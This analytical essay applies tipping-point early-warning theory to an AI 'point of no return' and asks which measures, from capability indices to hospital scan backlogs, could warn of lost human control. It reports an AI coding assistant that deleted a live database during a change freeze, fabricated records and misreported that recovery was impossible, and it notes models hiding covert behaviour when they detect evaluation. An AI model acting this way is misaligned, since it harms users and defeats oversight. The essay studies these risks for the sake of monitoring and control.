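# Candidate state variables and control parameters for an AI point of no return

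## The slow driver and the recovering state in early-warning theory

A tipping point is a value of some slowly changing condition at which a system's current state stops being stable and the system moves to another state, often abruptly. Ecologists and climate scientists use the idea to explain why a clear lake quickly turns turbid, or why ice ages end as suddenly as they seem to. Researchers in early-warning theory look for signs of an approaching tipping point in the system's small fluctuations, before the change is visible.

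Some people who work on AI risk expect a similar-sounding change, after which people can no longer correct, replace or withdraw the AI systems around them. If that change were a tipping point, the theory might help people detect it in advance. But applying the theory first requires naming two quantities. One changes slowly and weakens the system, and the other recovers from disturbances more and more slowly as the system weakens.

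### A ball in a valley

Picture a ball at the bottom of a valley. Its position is the *state variable*, the quantity that describes the system's present condition. A gust of wind pushes the ball uphill and it rolls back, so the bottom is a stable state. The *basin of attraction* is all the ground from which the ball would return to that bottom, and it ends at the hilltop. (The picture needs one correction. A real ball overshoots; this one moves as if through honey, at a speed that depends only on the slope under it.)

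The slow driver, or *control parameter*, changes the shape of the ground under the ball. It comes largely from outside the system, like nutrients washing into a lake from farms. As it changes, the valley grows shallower and the hilltop comes nearer. The system loses *resilience*, meaning it can absorb only smaller disturbances and takes longer to recover from them. At the tipping point the bottom of the valley disappears, and the ball rolls away even though the disturbances are no larger than before.

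*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009), the review that gathered this work from several sciences, uses a harvested population as its example. The state variable is the population's density and the control parameter is the maximum harvest rate. A moderately harvested population recovers quickly from a bad year, while a more heavily harvested one may look healthy but recover slowly.

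### The fold equation

The simplest equation with a tipping point of this sort is

dx/dt = r + x²

where x is the state variable and r the control parameter. It describes no lake or fishery in particular. Its use is that different systems with this type of tipping point, the *fold* or saddle-node bifurcation, behave alike near it, as Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, point out.

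The system rests where dx/dt is zero, that is, where x² = −r. As long as r is negative there are two such places, −√(−r) and +√(−r). To find out what happens near the lower one, put the system a small distance e away from it, so that x = −√(−r) + e, and substitute:

de/dt = −2√(−r) · e + e²

For small e the squared term is negligible, and the displacement shrinks in proportion to its own size. So −√(−r) is stable, and its *recovery rate* is 2√(−r). The same substitution at +√(−r) gives a displacement that grows, so that point is the hilltop. As r rises towards zero, the valley bottom and the hilltop approach each other, and they meet at r = 0. When r is above zero, there is no equilibrium and x increases without limit.

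The gap between the two resting points is also 2√(−r). In this equation, the recovery rate therefore equals the distance to the edge of the basin, so the recovery from a small, harmless push shows how large a push would drive the system out of the basin. Scheffer and colleagues report that in more realistic models the two still fall together, often nearly in proportion. The fall of the recovery rate towards zero is called *critical slowing down*, and every early-warning indicator discussed here derives from it.

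Nobody can disturb a whole ecosystem at will and time its recovery, but weather and accidents disturb it constantly. If small random disturbances of strength σ act continually on x, and x recovers at rate λ, then measurements one unit of time apart have a correlation of e^(−λ), called the *lag-1 autocorrelation*. The slower the recovery, the more each measurement resembles the one before. Disturbances add σ² to the variance in each unit of time, and recovery removes 2λ times the current variance, so the variance settles at σ²/(2λ).

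| r | Stable state | Distance to basin edge | Recovery rate | Recovery time | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance (in units of σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| −0.01 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 2.5 |

The recovery time is the inverse of the recovery rate, and is the time a displacement takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its size. The recovery time and the variance both rise tenfold from the first row to the last, but unevenly. When r has gone three quarters of the way to the tipping point, the recovery time has only doubled, so most of the warning comes in the last quarter of the way.

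The autocorrelations in the table hold only for measurements one unit of time apart. Measuring ten times as often would give 0.82 even at r = −1, far from the tipping point, and measuring a tenth as often would give only 0.14 at r = −0.01, close to it. An autocorrelation is therefore informative mainly as part of a trend, measured at a fixed interval that suits the recovery time. Detecting the trend also requires enough measurements. With twenty, the sampling error of an autocorrelation in this range is about 0.2, roughly the whole rise from the first row to the second.

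Variance has a different weakness in that it rises when the disturbances grow stronger, even if the system is as stable as ever. Autocorrelation does not depend on σ, the strength of the disturbances, which is a good reason to want both indicators to rise before trusting either. The variance also depends on how the disturbances arrive. Scheffer and colleagues give a version in which one random shock arrives at each time step and the system recovers in between. If the shocks keep the same typical size and each step lasts one unit, the variance rises about threefold across the same three values of r, instead of tenfold.

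In the harvested population that Scheffer and colleagues simulate, raising the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6 increased the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091 and the correlation between successive states from 0.76 to 0.90. They cite controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells as proof that critical slowing down occurs in physical systems. They also cite an analysis that found autocorrelation rising before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. The climate result is suggestive, but the analysis started from transitions already known to have happened, so it does not show how often autocorrelation rises without a transition following.

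Rising autocorrelation is also hard to detect in a climate or a civilisation because each has only one history. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) simulates the approach to a fold and two other kinds of bifurcation. Autocorrelation rises visibly when averaged over 10,000 runs, but in a single run it fluctuates so much that the rise is hard to make out.

### Hysteresis

The fold equation has no second valley: past the tipping point, x runs off to infinity. Real systems usually arrive somewhere, and then the question is whether they can come back. Clarke and colleagues use a model with two valleys, which apart from a factor for speed is

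dx/dt = x − x³/3 − μ

with μ as the control parameter. Start in the upper stable state, at x = 1.73 with μ = 0, and raise μ slowly. The state slides down to x = 1, which it reaches at μ = 2/3. There the upper state vanishes and the system falls to x = −2. Now bring μ back to zero, where it began. The system does not return; it sits at −1.73, in the other valley, and it will stay there until μ has gone all the way down to −2/3. This is *hysteresis*: restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state.

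Shallow lakes are the standard case. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a 2001 description of them. An undisturbed lake is clear and full of water plants. As nutrients run in from the land, the water hardly changes for a long time, until at a critical nutrient level it turns turbid and the plants largely vanish. The water clears again only at nutrient levels substantially lower than those at which the plants collapsed, because each state maintains itself. Plants keep the water clear, partly by sheltering the tiny grazers that eat algae, and clear water lets the plants grow. Once the plants are gone, fish eat the grazers and stir up mud while foraging, and the turbid water keeps the plants from returning.

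A lake can also recover if a disturbance pushes its state variable into the other basin of attraction, even when the control parameter stays the same. In whole-lake experiments, a drastic but temporary removal of fish permanently restored the clear state, provided that the nutrient level was not too high. Hysteresis therefore makes return difficult, sometimes very difficult, but not impossible. Whether there is "no return" depends on what the people at the lake are able and willing to do.

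### What the theory assumes

The derivation above treated r as a constant and let the system settle, which is reasonable only if the control parameter moves slowly compared with the system's recovery. To find out how slowly it must move, Clarke and colleagues simulated thousands of series in which μ rose towards the tipping point and thousands in which it stood still, and tested how well a rise in variance or autocorrelation distinguished the two. The indicators were useful only when the system's own timescale was less than about a tenth of the control parameter's, and even then only with a well-chosen length of data window. Much of the climate does not meet this condition. For the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, their crude estimate of the ratio between the two timescales is 0.3 to 6.

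The one-tenth figure comes from one simple model, so it is only a rough guide. By that figure, if a control parameter changed substantially within a year, the state variable would have to recover within about five weeks for its fluctuations to be informative. For control parameters that change faster than that, Clarke and colleagues found that comparing many parts of a system at one moment, instead of following the whole system through time, kept some predictive skill at ratios near 1, as long as the parts did not influence each other strongly.

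The disturbances must also be small. The derivation dropped the e² term, which is valid only while e is much smaller than the distance to the edge of the basin. At r = −0.01 that distance is 0.2, and with σ = 0.1 the formula gives fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.16. Ordinary fluctuations would therefore carry the system over the edge before r reached zero. The formula is also no longer reliable when fluctuations are this large relative to the distance. Strong disturbances may also make the system flicker between two stable states before it settles in one.

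Last, the transition must be one in which the stable state weakens and disappears as the control parameter moves. Some transitions give no such warning. Hastings and colleagues explain that a sudden shock, a chance run of disturbances or a control parameter that moves too fast can push a system out of a basin that has not weakened.

Early-warning signals can also give false alarms. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) analyses systems of several coupled variables in which a push to one variable passes to another and grows there before it dies away. Such a system can show rising variance and slower recovery, as it would when approaching a bifurcation, even if no bifurcation is near. In that case, the signals reflect the strength of the coupling.

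### The AI point of no return

The phrase "point of no return" entered the discussion of AI timelines largely through Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that people planning for an AI takeover should focus on the date they "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk" rather than the date of the takeover itself. That loss may come years before any AI holds power.

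He gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI agent is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the right goals, and rivals who do not believe in the danger will soon release their own. In the second, many weak and narrow systems have spread through the economy; their abilities improve faster than the methods for making them safe, and they are so profitable that slowing down is politically hopeless. In the third, AI that is good at persuasion and little else has damaged public reasoning so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. In none of these cases would machines visibly be in charge of anything. A companion post, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), adds that economic statistics would not reveal the date either. In a later review of that post, Kokotajlo stood by its claim that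 the point of no return will probably come before world economic growth accelerates.

Kokotajlo's definition refers to one group, those who are trying to reduce the risk, and to the influence they have now. For measurement, it is better to define the point of no return less personally, as the time after which people can no longer restore effective control over AI without losses they could not bear, whether or not harm has yet occurred. This date depends heavily on what losses people could bear. Like the removal of the fish, a new means of intervention can also move it.

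There are reasons to think of a tipping point here. Kokotajlo's second example could form a self-reinforcing loop, since wider use brings more money, and more money brings more resistance to any limit on use. A similar loop keeps a turbid lake turbid. The two cases also share outward calm before the change and, plausibly, hysteresis, since an organisation that dismissed its experts when it adopted an AI system does not get them back by switching the system off. One such change might also set off others, which the theory calls a tipping cascade.

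None of this establishes that a fold exists. Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline gradually over several years, and a gradual loss need not involve a threshold. Irreversibility does not imply a threshold either, since a fire can destroy an archive permanently without any slowing of recovery beforehand. In some cases even the irreversibility is doubtful. The forum discussion of *AI timelines and points of no return* includes a "soft" version, in which people could still turn the systems off but lack the political will. One participant objects that political will comes and goes, so it is unclear in what sense a point has been passed. In the theory's terms, low political will may be an ordinary fluctuation within a basin, and anyone who claims it is more than that has to show it. Evidence of slowing recovery would not settle the question alone, because Scheffer and colleagues note that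 recovery also slows, though less markedly, near steep but fully reversible thresholds.

Even if there is a fold, the point of no return need not coincide with it. Suppose r has just passed zero and reached 0.01. The old stable state is gone, but x moves slowly through the place where it used to be, taking about 31 units of time in this equation. Anyone who can push r back down early enough in that passage will save the system. Hastings and colleagues make the same observation about ecosystems, which quick action can rescue after they have in effect tipped. In Kokotajlo's first example, the point of no return comes before the fold, because r is still negative but nobody can stop it from reaching the tipping point. If that happened at r = −0.25, the recovery time would only have doubled, and someone waiting for a tenfold rise would see it only after it was too late to act.

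## Defining the transition and testing a candidate variable

The fold equation has one state variable and one control parameter by construction. Anyone applying it to AI has to decide what the system is and which change in it would be irreversible, and then choose the variable and the parameter. Many of the possible choices allow no early warning.

### Fixing the system and the loss

An AI developer, a hospital, an industry and a whole society can each lose control of AI, but they would lose different things.

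| System | What people could no longer do | What they could still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Withdraw a model after copies of it have left the company's computers | A faulty update, by going back to the earlier version |
| One organisation | Resume the work by hand after the staff who knew how have left | A month without AI at reduced output |
| A sector | Change supplier when every firm relies on the same system | The failure of one firm |
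| A society | Withdraw AI from payments, food supply and hospitals without unbearable losses | Withdrawal from one sector, with help from the others |

A loss to one organization is not necessarily a loss to its whole profession or industry. If a hospital's last doctor who can read scans unaided retires, the hospital can hire another as long as the profession still trains them. A failed AI system may bankrupt a firm, which is final for the firm but may hardly affect its industry. A warning signal from one hospital is therefore evidence about that hospital, but only weak evidence about medicine as a whole.

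*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcomes. It sets out a scale of warning levels based on seven kinds of AI behaviour, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. At Level 0 nobody has observed any of these behaviours. At Level 1 they occur only in research, at Level 2 sporadically in deployed systems, and at Level 3 in consistent patterns across deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

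In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about the report, Verma says the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends only on whether people could, in theory, still reverse the event. At Level 3 they could, but at Level 4 that ability may start to break down. The scale also includes a threshold beyond which nobody can restore a system to a safe state "without destructive measures".

Reversibility is the right basis for the line, but the criteria for the levels do not measure it. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 false user records, and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify this as deception, scheming and self-preservation. The incident combines these three behaviours with concealment and real harm, all of which are marks of Level 4. Yet Tkeshelashvili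 and colleagues also describe it as isolated and quickly contained.

Conversely, a hospital could dismiss everyone able to read scans without AI while its AI system behaved perfectly. It would then be unable to withdraw the system but would still be at Level 0. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise this kind of loss, in which people gradually cede control, but all seven of their behaviours are things that AI systems do.

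The definition should therefore state who can no longer restore what, within what time and with how much disruption. For an imaginary hospital, it might read, "The hospital can no longer go back to reading its scans without AI within six months unless it turns away more than one patient in twenty." The time limit is essential because a country can rebuild almost any profession in thirty years. Ecologists face the same problem, and *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes collapsed fisheries and similar cases as potentially irreversible "on management-relevant timescales". The numbers in such a definition are a choice, and different numbers may change whether the same hospital counts as past the point of no return.

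### Testing a control parameter

Suppose the hospital's managers propose a control parameter, the share of scans that the AI system reads without a doctor, and a state variable, the backlog of scans waiting for a report. The backlog jumps after a busy weekend and returns to its usual level, with a recovery time of five working days.

The share has to change slowly compared with the backlog. A substantial change in the share should take at least fifty working days, or ten weeks, by the rough one-tenth figure from Clarke and colleagues' simulations. If the managers raise the share from 20 to 80 per cent in one weekend, they will have no time to watch the backlog's recovery weaken. AI capability may change too quickly to meet this condition for any state variable that takes months to recover.

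The share should also depend little on the backlog. It meets this condition if the managers fix it in an annual plan. If they instead hand more scans to the AI system whenever the backlog grows, the share and the backlog affect each other, and the share becomes a second state variable. The managers then have to look for a control parameter earlier in the causal chain, perhaps the budget that limits how many doctors they can employ.

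A control parameter should move steadily in one direction. If the share rises in one quarter and falls in the next, the recovery time may rise and fall with it, and the trend over the whole year may be flat. The managers also need a record of the share that does not depend on the backlog data, to check whether slow recovery goes with a high share or with something else, such as a flu outbreak.

A quantity can pass all of these tests without weakening the system. For example, a larger share for the AI system may well speed up recovery at first, because software clears a backlog quickly. Only measurements of the recovery time at several values of the share can show whether increasing it slows recovery, speeds it up or has no effect.

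### Testing a state variable

A state variable needs something that brings it back toward its usual level after a disturbance. The backlog qualifies because doctors work overtime when it grows. The total number of scans the AI system has read only goes up, so it is unsuitable. Each value is close to the one before, which keeps the autocorrelation near 1 and would wrongly suggest that the system is always about to tip. A running total of AI incidents has the same defect. The number of new incidents each week might work better, provided that people respond to a bad week by bringing the number down.

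Testing a variable also requires frequent, mild disturbances whose effects someone can observe. Busy weekends and broken scanners disturb the backlog in this way. The stability of an emergency plan that nobody has ever used is unknown, even if the plan looks stable.

Finally, the interval between measurements must be shorter than the variable's recovery time. With a recovery time of five working days, daily counts of the backlog have a lag-1 autocorrelation of e^(−0.2), or 0.82. If the recovery time doubles to ten days, the autocorrelation rises to 0.90. In monthly counts, twenty working days apart, it would rise only from 0.02 to 0.14, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.29 for a year of twelve counts. Daily counts are much better, but even with a full year of them before the change and another year after it, the two values would differ by only about two standard errors.

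### Skill as a state and as a parameter

The doctors' skill at reading scans without AI could be either a state variable or a control parameter. Over a few weeks it is a control parameter for the backlog, because skill changes over years and one bad week of backlog hardly affects it. If the doctors come to read half as fast, they clear an excess half as quickly, and the recovery time doubles from five days to ten.

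Over several years the same skill is a state variable. It declines when doctors lack practice, and practice or retraining restores it. Its control parameter could be the share of scans that the AI system reads. (In some models lost skill also increases reliance on AI, so that the share becomes a state variable as well.)

If skill takes about six months to recover from a lapse, the share must change over five years or more to meet the one-tenth figure, and few organisations are likely to adopt AI that slowly. Skill would then be a valid state variable, but its fluctuations would give no usable warning. It is much more promising as a parameter for the backlog, although someone still has to measure it with tests taken without AI.

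### The drone experiment

Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, damaged the propellers of small four-rotor drones to test whether recovery slows before people lose control of a machine. Such a drone stays level only if an onboard computer constantly measures its motion and adjusts its rotor speeds. Propeller damage causes vibration, which disturbs the sensors and makes the computer overcorrect. At about 30 per cent damage, the drone consistently becomes uncontrollable, with its rotor speeds swinging rapidly as it flies off upwards. In demanding manoeuvres, this sometimes happens at 15 per cent.

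The experiment passes the tests above unusually well. The researchers set the damage themselves, at 0, 10 or 15 per cent of one propeller blade, and it stayed constant during each flight. The analysis used rotor speed, sampled 500 times a second, as the state variable. Vibration disturbs this speed and the computer restores it. The researchers recorded 247 flights of about a minute each, in which the drone hovered, flew in circles or visited the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind of a large fan. They removed slow trends from the rotor speeds, calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation in windows of 0.6 seconds, and took the median for each rotor in each flight.

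At 10 per cent damage the drone still flew almost exactly like an undamaged one, yet the autocorrelation had already risen. Van Beers and colleagues express the rise as a *probability of superiority*, the chance that a random value from the damaged flights exceeds a random value from the undamaged ones. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.59 at 10 per cent damage (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.63) and 0.76 at 15 per cent (0.72 to 0.80).

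These figures compare groups of flights, and a single reading is far less informative. If the values followed two bell curves of equal width, an alarm set to sound for 5 per cent of readings from undamaged drones would sound for about 9 per cent of readings at 10 per cent damage and about 26 per cent at 15 per cent damage. The damaged drones' values are more spread out, so the true figures would differ somewhat. Hundreds of readings can make up for a weak signal, but while a drone can supply that many in an afternoon, a hospital or a government cannot.

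The location of the damage also mattered. The rise was clear with 10 per cent damage to a rear rotor, which has to work harder because of the battery's weight, but was not statistically significant with the same damage to a front rotor. In an example from the preprint *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), most of the rise came from the damaged rotor, while the other three changed little. In wind, 10 per cent damage was hard to distinguish from a change in the wind, but 15 per cent damage was still clear.

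The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats the four rotors' values from one flight as independent, although all four went through the same manoeuvre and the same wind. But the analysis probably also understates the rise, because it includes only the 247 flights that ended without a crash and so leaves out those in which the drone was least stable.

Rotor speed is the controlling computer's output and the machine's input, so it reflects how the computer is working to keep the flight path normal. The flight path itself showed no sign of trouble at 10 per cent damage. In an organisation that oversees AI, the counterpart of rotor speed might be the corrections people make, such as overrides and repeated checks, while that of the flight path would be the quality of the finished work. That quality may look normal because people are making more and more corrections.

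Van Beers and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a healthy baseline for comparison, so a system already close to instability when monitoring begins may fail before any further shift appears. They also note that a rise in autocorrelation does not show how far away the threshold is or what is causing the trouble. The method also depends on an informative variable, and they call finding one an open challenge in many real systems.

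A second drone in the same study ran flight software that relied less on vibration-sensitive sensors, and it could still hover at 55 per cent damage. So 15 per cent damage is halfway to the limit for the first drone, but little more than a quarter of what the second can tolerate. Changing the controller moves the threshold and so requires a new baseline. This is a serious problem for AI, because a developer may replace a model before anyone has collected a baseline for it.

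Drones also become unstable differently from lakes. The preprint illustrates this with a weight on a spring. A controller pushes the weight back towards its resting place through a motor that responds late. The control parameter is the *gain*, K, which is how strongly the controller reacts. The weight settles when K is below 4.59, but above that each late push adds to the swing. The equations give recovery times of about 2.7 seconds at K = 0.5, 4.6 seconds at K = 1.5 and 12 seconds at K = 3. Recovery slows, as it does before a fold, but there is no second valley, and turning the gain down makes the system stable again. The drone flights are good evidence that slowing can precede a loss of control, but they provide no evidence about hysteresis.

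Unlike a propeller, an AI system may also be able to conceal damage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite tests in which AI models showed less covert behaviour when they recognised that they were being evaluated. A variable that an AI system can influence in this way may look healthy for reasons unrelated to resilience.

### Variables that do not slow

Even close to a fold, the variable that is about to collapse may recover as fast as ever. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, demonstrate this with a model of young prey, adult prey and a predator that eats only the adults. Predator numbers are a state variable here because they depend on the prey. (In the drone preprint's comparison model of overgrazed land, the animals' consumption is a parameter, as if a farmer fixed the size of the herd.)

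They slowly raised the predators' death rate until, at about 0.553, the predator population collapsed. At each step they ran the model for 60,000 time units, so a shortage of data cannot explain a missing signal. Neither the predators nor the adult prey showed any warning in variability or autocorrelation. The young prey did, but only when random disturbances struck the young alone or all three groups independently. When the disturbances struck only the adults, or all three groups identically, no variable showed a warning.

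Recovery does slow near every fold, but only in one direction, that is, for one particular combination of changes in the variables. In this model that combination consists almost entirely of a change in the young prey, and the equations make the reason visible. The predators' numbers are in balance at only one density of adult prey, so the predators pull the adults back whenever they stray from it. The young leave their group by growing up or dying, at a total rate of

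J/(1 + J²) + 0.05J

where J is their density. While J is low, extra young animals raise this rate, which removes the surplus. But crowding slows their growth, and at J = 1.12 a small surplus no longer raises the rate, so nothing removes it. The rate at that point is 0.553, which is also the predators' critical death rate. Beyond it the young crowd one another, few of them grow up, and the predators starve.

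Identical disturbances give no warning for a related reason. A bad spell directly reduces the number of young prey, but it also kills predators, so more adult prey survive and produce young. Near the fold, these two effects almost cancel.

Boerlijst and colleagues point out that people who monitor fish stocks often count only the mature fish. A hospital could make a similar mistake by testing only its experienced doctors while its trainees never learn to read a scan unaided. An outage that hits every department at once may also be a poor test of resilience if its effects on different groups offset one another.

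We don't know how common such silent collapses are. Boerlijst and colleagues found three in published ecological models, and expect warnings to be less pronounced in systems with more variables. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded that early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data. The absence of slowing in one variable is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

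It becomes stronger evidence if someone has shown that the variable does slow when the system weakens. The drone researchers could show this because they weakened the drone on purpose. A hospital could try something similar in one department by reducing the number of doctors on duty in small steps and timing how long the backlog takes to clear. Nobody can run such a trial on a whole society, so the choice of variable has to rest on results from smaller systems and on an argument that the large one works the same way.

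## AI capability as the control parameter

The obvious candidate for the slow driver is the capability of AI models. It has risen for years, and a few developers outside institutions such as hospitals and ministries determine it. A plausible mechanism is that people give more capable models more work and find that work harder to check. But testing capability as a control parameter requires a number, and the available scales differ even on how much further capability has to rise.

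### Task length

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50 per cent time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times professionals on tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve of success rate against task length to find where it crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the model works on them. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

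OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), but METR's confidence interval for the last figure was 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

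The problem was a shortage of tasks too hard for the best models. METR (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. Suppose, generously, that all 31 took 16 hours, and that the odds of success halve whenever the length of a task doubles. A model that solves 60 per cent of them has odds of 1.5 to 1 at 16 hours, so its horizon, the task length at which its odds are even, is 24 hours. But with only 31 tasks, the standard error of the 60 per cent is nearly nine points, and a change of one standard error down or up moves the horizon to 17 or 35 hours.

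*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is now about a working week and the doubling time is 3.6 months. The 16-hour limit applied to the old suite, but the new one will also reach a limit once models solve its longest tasks.

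Because the horizon grows so fast, even large errors in its level correspond to short delays. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, and could not rule out 60. At a doubling time of four months, those corrections equal two and five months of progress. Horizons differ more between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, which would put that work about two years behind programming if both improve equally fast.

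The tasks may not resemble the work over which people might lose control. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that in real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time horizon may therefore be a fair measure of the AI work that reaches review at a software company, but it is a poor measure of how far a government could rely on AI advice.

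### A composite index

The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, so that it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. Each model needs at least four scores to be included. The index uses models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, then gives every model a single score. It has no fixed ceiling because new benchmarks can replace old ones that become too easy, but it stops working if there are no harder benchmarks to add.

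GPT-4 scores 126. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162 (90 per cent interval 159 to 166), the highest of any model released up to the beginning of August. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The index's units are arbitrary because Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, a website that charts the index, points out that only the distance between two models' scores is meaningful. Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. Anyone who sets a threshold on this scale should state it as a distance from a named model and recalculate it after every refit.

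The horizon grows exponentially while the index grows linearly, so how close a threshold looks depends on the scale. Suppose that people lose control at a horizon of 160 hours and that the best model is at 40 hours. Capability has then gone a quarter of the way measured in hours, but more than four fifths of the way measured in doublings since GPT-4's four minutes, with about eight months left. Section 1 observed that most of the warning comes in the last quarter of the way. This holds on the scale on which the driver enters the equation, and nobody knows which scale that is for AI.

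### Performance relative to an expert

The point at which AI equals a human expert seems to be a natural threshold. OpenAI's GDPval test compares the two on tasks from 44 professional fields. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that, by OpenAI's account, GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 per cent in December 2025, against 38.8 for GPT-5. At that pace, scores would soon approach the maximum of 100 per cent. By November 2026 OpenAI was reporting results on a second version of the test, with longer projects.

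In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model how people lose skills that they delegate to AI. They derive a threshold at about 0.85 of an expert's capability, and in their simulations average human skill falls steeply once AI passes it. To place real models on this scale, they divide each model's score on each of four tests by a human score, count any ratio above 1 as 1, and average the four ratios.

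| Model | General knowledge | Programming | Medical licensing exam | Bar exam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.96 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On this scale AI reached the threshold in March 2023, within a single model generation. If that is right, the time for early warning ended before most organisations had begun to use these systems. But Park and colleagues note that a less favourable estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would lower its average to 0.83, just under the threshold. The choice of tests has a larger effect. GPT-4 averages 0.82 without the medical exam and 0.93 without the programming test. The threshold moved between 0.82 and 0.92 when Park and colleagues varied the model's assumptions, so leaving out one test can shift GPT-4's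 average to about either end of that range.

The cap is a worse defect, because a model that matches the human scores and one that far exceeds them both get 1. Since GPT-4, METR's horizon has grown about 600-fold, from four minutes to a working week, while the average ratio can rise by at most 0.14. Removing the cap would hardly help, because exam scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. With the human scores that Park and colleagues use (about 90, 100, 87 and 90 per cent), a perfect model would average only 1.09. The cap also matters for their theory, in which, without random disturbances, the system tips only when the ratio reaches 1, the highest value the capped ratio can take.

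The exam scores are also not connected to capability in the simulations, which determines how much work people hand over. Hospitals do not hand over their patients to an AI system just because it gets a perfect score on a medical exam. Park and colleagues treat the exam ratios as upper bounds, and say that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model until long-term studies test it. A more useful ratio would compare quantities without a ceiling, such as the time or money that a person and an AI system need for work of the same quality.

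### Benefit net of price

METR has proposed one such measure, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is the better buy below that budget, and people are the better buy above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed. Six AI models, each given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons ranging from $0 to $3,300. OpenAI claimed in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 did professional work for less than one per cent of an expert's cost. Both figures can be right because the tasks differ, so a single expenditure horizon cannot describe AI in general.

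Net benefit is closer than raw capability to what makes an organisation adopt AI, but it also changes with prices. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a model that costs 20 per cent less per unit of text than its predecessor, and claimed a higher score on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

Once AI is cheap, further price cuts add little to the net benefit of using it. A report might cost $300 when a person writes it and $6 when an AI system does, plus $100 for someone to check the AI's version. Using the AI then saves $194. Halving the price of the AI raises the saving to $197, while halving the cost of checking raises it to $244. At that stage, net benefit depends mainly on the checking, and an organisation that skips the checks will record a larger benefit than it actually gets.

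### Is capability slow enough?

If a doubling of the horizon counts as a substantial change and takes four months, the state variable can take up to about twelve days to recover, using the rough one-tenth figure from section 1. The recovery times below are illustrative.

| State variable | Recovery time | Growth of the horizon in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog in a review queue | 1 week | 4 per cent |
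| Staff's skill without AI | 6 months | 2.8-fold |
| A profession that must train new specialists | 5 years | about 33,000-fold, if the trend lasted |

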